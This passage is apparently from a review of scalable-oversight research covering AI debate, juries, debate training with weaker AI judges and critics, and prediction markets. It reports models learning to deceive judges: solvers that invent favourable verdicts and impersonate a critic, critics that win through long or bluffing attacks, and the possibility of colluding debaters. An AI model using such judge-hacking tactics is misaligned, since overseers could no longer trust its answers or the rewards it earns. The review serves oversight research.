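Liu and colleagues first showed each manipulated debate to six AI models acting as simulated judges. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the manipulative style and none changed the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version and tried again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and typical rhetoric of the same kind would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win also selects for arguments that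 work. A model that practised on people for thousands of debates could find much more effective arguments than those that passed this screen, which required success with only one of the six AI judges.

The honest side also had a disadvantage that it would not have in a real debate. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or asked what a piece of jargon meant, although pointing out flaws is an opponent's main job. The experiment therefore shows that these styles influence people when nobody answers them, but not how much a good reply would reduce that influence. It also included no debates in which both sides used manipulative styles. Two equally capable debaters trained to win might both adopt them, and the effects could then largely cancel out.

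After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly identified which side had used it, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges about rhetoric might therefore help, but participants may have been readier to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could come from the stories rather than the speaking order. Every debate about a given story used the same order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been harder. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing every debate in both orders.

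Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, perhaps with a checklist. That might work for detective stories, where a physical clue often identifies the culprit, but other subjects would need different instructions.

AI systems have also become much more persuasive than these four styles suggest. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasive debaters don't necessarily spoil a debate if both sides are equally skilled. But an unopposed adviser with these skills is more dangerous than the human consultants of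 2023, and experiments with student debaters understate what a dishonest side can now do.

### Juries and judge hacking

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce this danger.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies the same weakness in the institute's own safety case. It distinguishes the full process of reasoning and human judgement, which would be impractical to carry out, from the debate that lets a judge skip most of the steps. The full process includes decisions about when to consult people and how to train the judges. If that process would reach a wrong answer because people are biased, a debate that correctly predicts its result will reach the same wrong answer.

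Adding jurors helps only against arguments that fool a minority of people. An argument that fools 30% of people will win over a majority of jurors in about 22% of randomly chosen three-person juries, but in only about 8% of eleven-person juries. For an argument that fools 60% of people, those figures rise to about 65% and 75%. A debater who can choose between the two arguments will use the second. Jurors therefore need to differ in the mistakes they make, so that no single argument fools most of them.

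Carro and colleagues provide some early evidence on juries. After their experiment, they sorted 216 participants from three of its conditions into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the best result for human judges in the study.

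Most of that 19-point rise came from the debate, since the individual members also became more accurate. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Voting therefore added roughly the four points that arithmetic predicts, but required three times as much human work. Confidence weighting improved the result by only two groups out of 72.

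The make-up of the group mattered more than the vote. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time when at least two of the three members had started with the right general belief, but only 42% of the time, up from 19%, when at least two had started with the wrong one. An organiser who doesn't know the answer can't select members for holding the right belief. Choosing people with different backgrounds might at least prevent one mistaken belief from dominating, but the study did not test deliberately diverse groups.

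These results also describe ordinary debates, not attempts at judge hacking. The debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned, did not know what their judges believed and had not been trained to exploit them. Suppose a liar's rhetoric took 8.6 points off the average accuracy of 59%. The judges would then be right about half the time, and a majority vote among independent judges who are right half the time is no more accurate than a single judge. The two experiments differ too much to support a forecast, but the calculation shows how easily a shared bias could eliminate the gain from voting.

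UK AISI lists as an open question whether supervision improves if organisers weight people's ratings by confidence or let them discuss a case first. Confidence was somewhat informative in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. In consultancy, however, an unopposed adviser raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. If confident votes count for more, a debater can gain by making the people it misleads feel certain.

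Discussion did not make people more accurate. In one condition, groups of two to four participants talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who exchanged messages with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

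Larger juries would be more accurate if their members' mistakes were independent, but high accuracy can require many jurors. If each juror is right 59% of the time on every question, a majority vote needs about 50 jurors to be right 90% of the time. Training could greatly reduce that number. If each juror were right 80% of the time, three would be enough to reach about 90%.

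## Training models by debate before a weaker AI judge

The human judges in these experiments assessed models that were already trained, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Copies of a model argue, the judge's verdict serves as the reward, and over many debates the model should learn to give answers that stand up to criticism.

Training a model by debate takes far more verdicts than people can give. In a small training run in 2026, Wells and colleagues used 512 debates for each update to their model, or 51,200 debates over 100 updates. The computing cost about $250. A person who spent ten minutes on each debate would need more than 8,500 hours, or over four years of full-time work. Larger runs also involve longer material. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single attempt at a long task can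 run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Developers therefore use a language model as the judge, a method called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who work at Google DeepMind, expect current AI systems to judge the training of the next generation. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and change the rules when something goes wrong.

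### How a model learns its judge's mistakes

In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, the judge scores them, and each update makes solutions like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but 90% of wrong ones that say every step has been verified. Wrong solutions that make this claim are then accepted more often than correct ones, so the model will make the claim more and more often. If the judge is *frozen*, meaning it does not change during training, it will keep accepting these solutions at the same rate.

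Such tricks can also carry over to new problems more easily than real skill does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), whose paper the blog post summarises, cut their training data to a fifth. A model rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by a judge. The researchers think this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with some.

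The reward does not reveal the difference, because it rises whether the model is learning mathematics or learning to fool the judge. Researchers who know the true answers can instead measure how closely the verdicts follow them. Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects and FP the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

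Suppose a model solves 70 problems out of 100. At first the judge accepts 65 of the 70 correct solutions and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.63. Later the judge accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94, but the model still solves 70 problems and the MCC has fallen to 0.29.

### Adding a critic

One remedy is to give the judge a *critic*, a model that looks for errors in the solution and reports them. Critics were first used to help people. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote text that was harder to criticise. This matters for debate because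 the critic must still be able to find the solver's errors as both improve.

Earlier researchers mostly trained debaters on the QuALITY stories and assigned each side an answer to defend. A 2023 attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain. Kenton and colleagues instead had the model write its own solutions and tested whether those solutions improved.

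The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary school students. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems alone. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

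In each debate, the solver wrote a solution and the critic wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided eight times, independently, whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the true answers, which served as an approximate upper limit. In the runs with a judge, they used the true answers only to measure the results:

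| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.7 percentage points, and adding the critic recovered 2.1 of them:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences. Kenton and colleagues give a lower 95% bound of 73.7% for debate, at which the critic would have recovered only 23% of the gap. That bound is itself too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The upper limit also comes from a single run.

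With the judge alone, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. This difference matters more than the difference between the peaks, because comparing peaks assumes that someone can stop training at the best moment. The researchers could find that moment because they had an answer key, but nobody has one for the tasks that most need an AI judge.

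Expert audits could replace the answer key, but they would be expensive. An organiser would need about 1,250 expert verdicts from before a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, and another 1,250 from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The stopping point matters much less with a method that stays near its peak, but that method is slower to train. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

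### What the models learned to do

One problem shows how the solver deceived the judge when there was no critic. A boss puts nine letters, numbered in order, on top of a secretary's pile at various times of day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The solver answered 128. Any set of the first seven letters might be left, which gives 2⁷ possibilities, and the solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives. If k older letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible set of older letters gives 704.

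The solver filled the rest of its solution with imaginary verdicts instead of checking its assumption. It wrote that the judge would find the logic clean and that "Bob can't find flaws", though Bob was the critic's name and no critic was taking part. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

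Solvers trained with a critic did not develop these habits, though they still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which often persuaded the judge. In one debate, the solver placed the minimum of an expression at a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer. The critic also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording, but this seldom won it a majority of the votes.

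The rewards shaped the models' behaviour more than the instructions did. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution, but both kinds ended up attacking almost every solution. They also told some solvers to give wrong answers, and early in training one of these wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Later these solvers ignored the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is following a prompt.

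### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can also earn its reward by fooling the judge. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed, probably because a solver that loses every debate earns the same reward for correct and wrong solutions, so the reward can't teach it to prefer correct ones.

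Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the text the judge could see, so the critic could still reason privately at length. All three limits kept training stable, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

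A word limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can say in fifty words that a number cannot be negative, but may need more to explain a subtle flaw in a long proof. The solver could then learn to make mistakes that take more than 150 words to expose.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't object in principle to a critic that bluffs. After training, users receive only the solver's first answer, so the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on that answer. They would like the critic to argue as hard as a lawyer making a case regardless of the truth. But the critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, which had nothing to do with the mathematics, disappointed them.

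Wells and colleagues observed similar behaviour, but with a different effect on accuracy. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solver, then attacked in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and stayed above that of a solver trained without a critic.

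This is possible because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training favours them. Accuracy can therefore improve while the judge gets worse, as long as the critic's attacks succeed less often against correct solutions than against wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems at the start, which left less for it to learn. Wells and colleagues also ran too few experiments to separate the critic's effect from chance.

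A chance to reply can protect the solver from a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed constantly, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Adding a rebuttal from the solver made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, where a rebuttal had made no difference.

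The researchers also tried to train a critic to be honest by rewarding it whenever the judge's verdict matched the true answer, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly, although in a separate test it had learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. So the difficulty was in convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

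*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that a little noise in the judge's feedback can make what the model learns disproportionately less accurate, and that agents who cooperate can sometimes do better than opponents. But cooperation alone would not have solved the problem in the honesty experiment, where the critic had every reason to help and still struggled to persuade the judge.

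### Whether the critic has to train too

Training two roles at once is difficult and expensive, so it would help to know whether a critic that never learns would do just as well. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without training anything. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. They then imitated training by *best-of-n* selection, which draws n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one with rank r is

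(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the solution the judge rates highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random draw. The critic's side works the same way but keeps the critique that most reduces the solver's score. Researchers can therefore strengthen either side separately and measure the effect on the solver's accuracy.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this and also reduced judge hacking on formal mathematical proofs. But a critic that chose the best of ten critiques improved accuracy no more than one that wrote a single critique. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but worsened results on proofs. On proofs, letting the solver think for longer helped more than debate.

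Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. In their preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic worked no better than the judge alone. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-n selection can only choose among outputs a model already produces, whereas long training can produce solutions unlike anything the critic has seen, and a frozen critic cannot adapt to them. Arcadia Alignment's main results also rest on only 28 questions, with enough uncertainty to hide a modest benefit from a better critic. The critics also had no private space to reason, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which probably made the judge distrust them.

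### When a critique helps the judge

A critique can improve training only if it improves at least some of the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether critiques do so on programming problems and visual puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Without training the models, it compared debate, in which the critic was free to agree with the proposed solution, with consultancy, in which the solver defended its own solution.

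The researchers measured the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages a judge's performance on correct solutions and on wrong ones. Plain accuracy can be misleadingly high for a judge that accepts every solution. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because it never identifies a wrong solution.

The researchers also read samples of the judges' explanations and recorded how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself:

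| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

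The first three gains are statistically significant, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. These gains came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the most harmful error in training because it rewards bad work.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment cannot show which one matters more. A developer could test for these conditions before training, using a sample of problems with known answers.

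For the three successful pairs, a single critique was enough. A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique also takes much less compute than several rounds. But these critics had not trained against their judges, and Kenton and colleagues found rebuttals useful when a weak judge faced a critic that had.

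*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairs on mathematics and reported that debate helped in five of the eight cases. One of the new successes, gpt-oss on mathematics, is a success only in comparison with consultancy. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but it was 0.750 when the judge read only the solution. The consultant had misled the judge, and debate only avoided that harm. The evidence for the three original successes is stronger. For example, the Gemini judge scored 0.719 with the solution alone and 0.906 after debate.

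A reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because judges say yes less often after a debate. Elasky and colleagues calculated that random verdicts with the same proportions of yes and no would produce only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on programming. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller but still substantial, at 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairs.

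The judges may also have relied on the critics more than the reviews of their explanations suggest. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critics' answers without checking them. This works well as long as the critic is accurate, but in training, a critic rewarded for winning could exploit the judge's trust.

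These results may help explain the mixed findings of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues in 2024. If a critic helps only certain judges, an average over many combinations of models and tasks could easily show little or no benefit. But the studies used different forms of debate. In the 2024 study, one debater always had to oppose the other, whereas the critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues could agree with a correct solution.

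### Tasks without an answer key

All the training results so far come from problems with answers that a computer can check, which need an AI judge least. Nobody has yet shown that debate improves training on open-ended research, writing or decisions that depend on people's values. A critic can refute a calculation by pointing to the wrong line, but an objection to a research plan may be a matter of opinion. Persuasive language could therefore influence the verdict more, as it did with some of the human judges.

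Mathematics may have made the judge's work harder in one respect. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a mistake in it can still end with the right number. A judge who agrees that a step is wrong may still have to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict. On tasks where the reasoning itself matters, finding one serious error could be enough to decide.

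The theoretical protocols have had even less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still found misaligned incentives.

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the judge also came from the same family of models as the debaters. This may help the judge understand the debaters' arguments, but the judge may also share their blind spots. People supervising a much more capable system would differ on both counts. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to deceive the judge, so they see debate mainly as a way to keep a model from becoming misaligned during training, and less as a way to control one that already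 is.

To test debate on tasks without an answer key, they suggest training with a small solver and a small judge, then having a much stronger model grade the results. The stronger model would serve the role that experts have in sandwiching. It could share some of the smaller judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers, and the solver might then appear to improve by exploiting them. Experts could check for this by grading a random sample of the same answers.

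## Markets that predict what a person will conclude

In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger (2020) combined debate with forecasting. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will believe about a question after hearing every relevant argument. Another model, the adversary, earns reward for arguments that change this estimate. The scheme depends on the kind of influence that the organisers of Van Nostrand's trial tried to prevent.

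### One question, round by round

For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the person will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary makes whichever argument it expects to move this estimate furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing.
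4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

In each round, the adversary's reward is the size of the change in the estimate. The predictor receives a penalty for each estimate that differs from the person's final answer. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary, so users get answers without anyone arguing or judging.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge needs to close for repairs. The person is a busy engineer, and both models have read the whole inspection file. Early in training, a session might go as follows:

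| Adversary's argument | Predictor's estimate | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | |
| Inspectors found cracks along the main girder | 80% | 50 |
| Close-up photographs show that the cracks are only in the paint | 20% | 60 |
| The photographs miss one end of the girder | 25% | 5 |
| The bridge is 60 years old | 25% | 0 |

The engineer reads the four arguments and answers 25%. The predictor's estimate of 80% was 55 points too high, so it receives a large penalty. After many such sessions, it learns to discount a report of cracks when the file also contains photographs that explain them. It now starts at 25% and stays there when the adversary mentions the cracks, so the adversary gets no reward for that argument. The cracks would still alarm an engineer who read nothing else, but the adversary's reward depends on the engineer's predicted final view, which she will form after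 seeing the photographs.

The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event they are betting on. Suppose a trader spends $100 on 250 contracts that cost 40 cents each and pay a dollar if the answer is "yes". If the trader can then raise the chance of "yes" to 60%, the contracts are worth $150. Once no such move is profitable, the price already reflects everything a manipulator could do. In Hubinger's scheme, arguments replace manipulation and the predictor's estimate replaces the price.

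### Conditions for a useful answer

Hubinger requires a *myopic* adversary, one that pursues only the current round's reward, because of an objection to an earlier proposal. Katja Grace had suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever their information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano objected that the liar would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments.

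For example, suppose a decisive argument would move the estimate from 30% to 60%, while a misleading one would move it from 30% to 10%. A myopic adversary makes the decisive argument and earns 30 points. An adversary that plans ahead makes the misleading argument first, earning 20 points, and then the decisive one, earning another 50. Hubinger suggests using the predictor to help inspect the adversary's internal workings for signs of planning, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work.

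The estimate also has to settle, and one reader worried that the adversary would prevent this by switching arguments whenever the predictor became accurate. In the bridge example, once the estimate stays at 25%, the adversary has no reason to mention the photographs. If it mentions only the cracks, the engineer may answer 80%. The predictor then learns to raise its estimate, which makes it profitable to mention the photographs again, and the cycle can repeat.

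Even a stable estimate is useful only if the person's final belief is sound. Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, even after hearing every reply. As a partial safeguard, he suggests saving a copy of the adversary with each argument, so that later versions can question that copy and expose any lies.

Some questions may also take people far longer to settle than any training session. A reader gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people still disagree about. The predictor might report what the person would believe after the usual number of rounds, and its answer would not show users that it had done so.

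### How the incentives differ from debate

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) calls market making a variant of debate. Unlike a debater, who defends one answer, the adversary in market making can earn reward by refuting its own earlier argument. It can also argue for any number of positions, while a debate usually compares two.

Debate can settle questions that depend on far more evidence than the judge can read. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coin flips came up heads. A person can look at only 20 of the flips and assumes that half of the rest were heads. If the adversary reveals flips at random, the person's estimate will be about 502. An accurate predictor of that estimate will therefore answer 502, even if the true number, 600, is available to it. Two debaters could instead keep halving the list, as in the prime-counting example, until they disagreed about a single flip.

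Hubinger's solution is to let the adversary quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. If the predictor gives 310 heads for the first 500 flips and 290 for the rest, the person only has to add two numbers. This works if the smaller questions eventually lead to something the person can check. Otherwise, two wrong answers can support each other. For instance, the adversary could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and vice versa. An opponent in a debate could point out that this reasoning is circular.

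### A test without the market's reward

Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* first showed that freely downloadable language models could play both roles, but it did not include the training or measure whether the answers improved.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. In each session, the same model played both predictor and adversary. The predictor gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. The adversary tried to move that probability as far as possible, and the predictor then judged again with all the earlier arguments in view. A session ended after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. No person took part, so the predictor was giving its own opinion, not forecasting someone else's.

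The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first judgement to the last, in percentage points:

| Questions about | Qwen (7 models) | GPT (5 models) | Llama (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +6.1 | +2.7 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +6.1 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | +6.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral intuitions | +6.0 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Justice | +10.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

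The published GPT average for justice is −1.0, but this seems to leave out the smallest model, and the average across all five GPT models is −0.3. Qwen models improved in 33 of 35 combinations of model and question set, while GPT and Llama models improved in only 25 of 45. The GPT model gpt-oss-120b became less accurate on four of the five question sets.

Comparing the model's first and last judgements cannot separate the market's effect from the effect of extra thinking, because by the end the model had considered the question between three and ten times. Extra thinking alone can help a great deal, as step-by-step reasoning did on the school mathematics problems in *Select-Then-Decompose*. A fairer comparison would give the model as many attempts and as much text, but no adversary. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved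 more on its own starting point.

The researchers relied on instructions and did not train any model on the market's reward, so the adversary gained nothing by moving the estimate, and the predictor lost nothing when a misleading argument moved it. The experiment therefore could not show whether a predictor would learn to ignore arguments that later arguments overturn. The stopping rule was also loose enough that three estimates of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.61 would count as settled, even though the answer had changed from no to yes.

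### Pricing information for a better-informed buyer

Paying for information by its immediate effect can encourage a seller to leave out important context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows a persuasive claim that would raise this to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. Suppose the buyer pays for the expected improvement in the forecast's logarithmic score, measured here in bits:

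| Seller reveals | Buyer's forecast | Value judged from what the buyer has seen | Value judged from both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 40% | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Claim and context | 20% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The seller earns seven times as much by hiding the context, even though a buyer who sees only the claim makes a worse forecast than one who sees nothing.

An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, had a language model inspect information for the buyer before deciding whether to pay. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's *recursive inspection protocol*, the model can also buy information about what it is inspecting, such as missing context. It can inspect that information in the same way, down to a fixed depth.

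All the information the model buys remains available for the final decision. Suppose someone is choosing between rice and raw legumes. The model learns that raw legumes are toxic, and then that boiling removes the toxins. If it used the second fact only to decide whether to buy the first, the person would eat rice and miss boiled legumes, the healthier option.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a buyer who has not yet seen any offers should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information. They built a working server for such a market but did not measure its performance.

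One proposed reward for training AI models extends Hubinger's idea beyond yes-or-no questions. Copies of a model take turns adding information until the next copy expects no gain from adding more. The person making the decision then uses everything they now know to score each contribution by how much it improved that decision. A copy that changed the person's mind for the worse therefore loses reward, even if the change was large.

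In theory, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably correct, so the others stay silent. But this may not be the best information available. Suppose a misleading reply can cheaply discredit a true argument, and answering that reply would cost 100 times what the right decision is worth. The first copy will then withhold the true argument.

*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much the payment rule can matter. Traders bet on up to 60 contracts about dataset releases, while a monitor supplied evidence that also helped to settle them. When the researchers paid the monitor for each report instead of for new evidence, it filled the record with repeated reports. The average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run.

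*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market from evidence that traders submit when no outside answer is available. In a market on which of two language models is better at a task, for example, traders could submit test questions as well as bets. Once enough questions had arrived, a lottery weighted towards the model with more correct answers would pick the winner. With one possible weighting, a model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would beat one that answered 50 correctly in 73% of draws. The lottery limits what a trader can gain by withholding an unfavourable question, because one question changes the odds only slightly.

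### Whether AI traders pool what they know

Hubinger's scheme has a single predictor, but a market could also combine facts held by different traders. This works only if each trader can infer what the others know from their trades. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this.

Three models took turns trading on whether a company's profits would be high, which depended on whether sales were high in countries A, B and C. Prices followed the same kind of formula as in Replication Markets. There were four versions:

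| Version | What each trader knew | Profits are high if | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sales in one country | At least two countries have high sales | High in all three |
| Medium | Sales in one country | All three have high sales | High in A and B, low in C |
| Hard | Sales in one country | All three have high sales | High in all three |
| Very hard | Sales in two countries | Exactly two have high sales | High in all three |

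In every version, the traders together had enough information to settle the question, and economic theory predicts that fully rational traders would move the price to the right answer. In the easy version, trader 1 sees high sales in country A and should move the price to 75%. Trader 2 can infer those sales from the price and also sees high sales in country B, so trader 2 knows that profits will be high.

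The very hard version requires a longer chain of reasoning. Trader 1 sees high sales in B and C, and trader 2 sees high sales in A and C. Neither knows whether sales are also high in the third country, so both should set the price at 50%. Trader 3 sees high sales in A and B and has to work out whether sales in C are high. If sales in C were low, trader 2 could have inferred from trader 1's price that sales in B were high, and would have moved the price to 100%. Because trader 2 left it at 50%, sales in C must be high, and the answer is no.

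Galanis ran 3,500 markets with eight models in January 2026, and another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median final probability of the right answer, January | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 73% | 50% |
| Markets ending within 0.1 of the right answer, four most capable January teams | 66.0% | 86.8% | 43.8% | 22.2% |
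| Markets ending within 0.1 of the right answer, April models | 80.6% | 100% | 51.4% | 16.7% |

In the very hard version, the April models made fewer confident mistakes than the teams in the first set of January markets did overall, but they found the right answer no more often. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, while the share within 0.1 of 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. A price near 0.5 does less harm than a confident error, but it doesn't help a reader identify the right answer.

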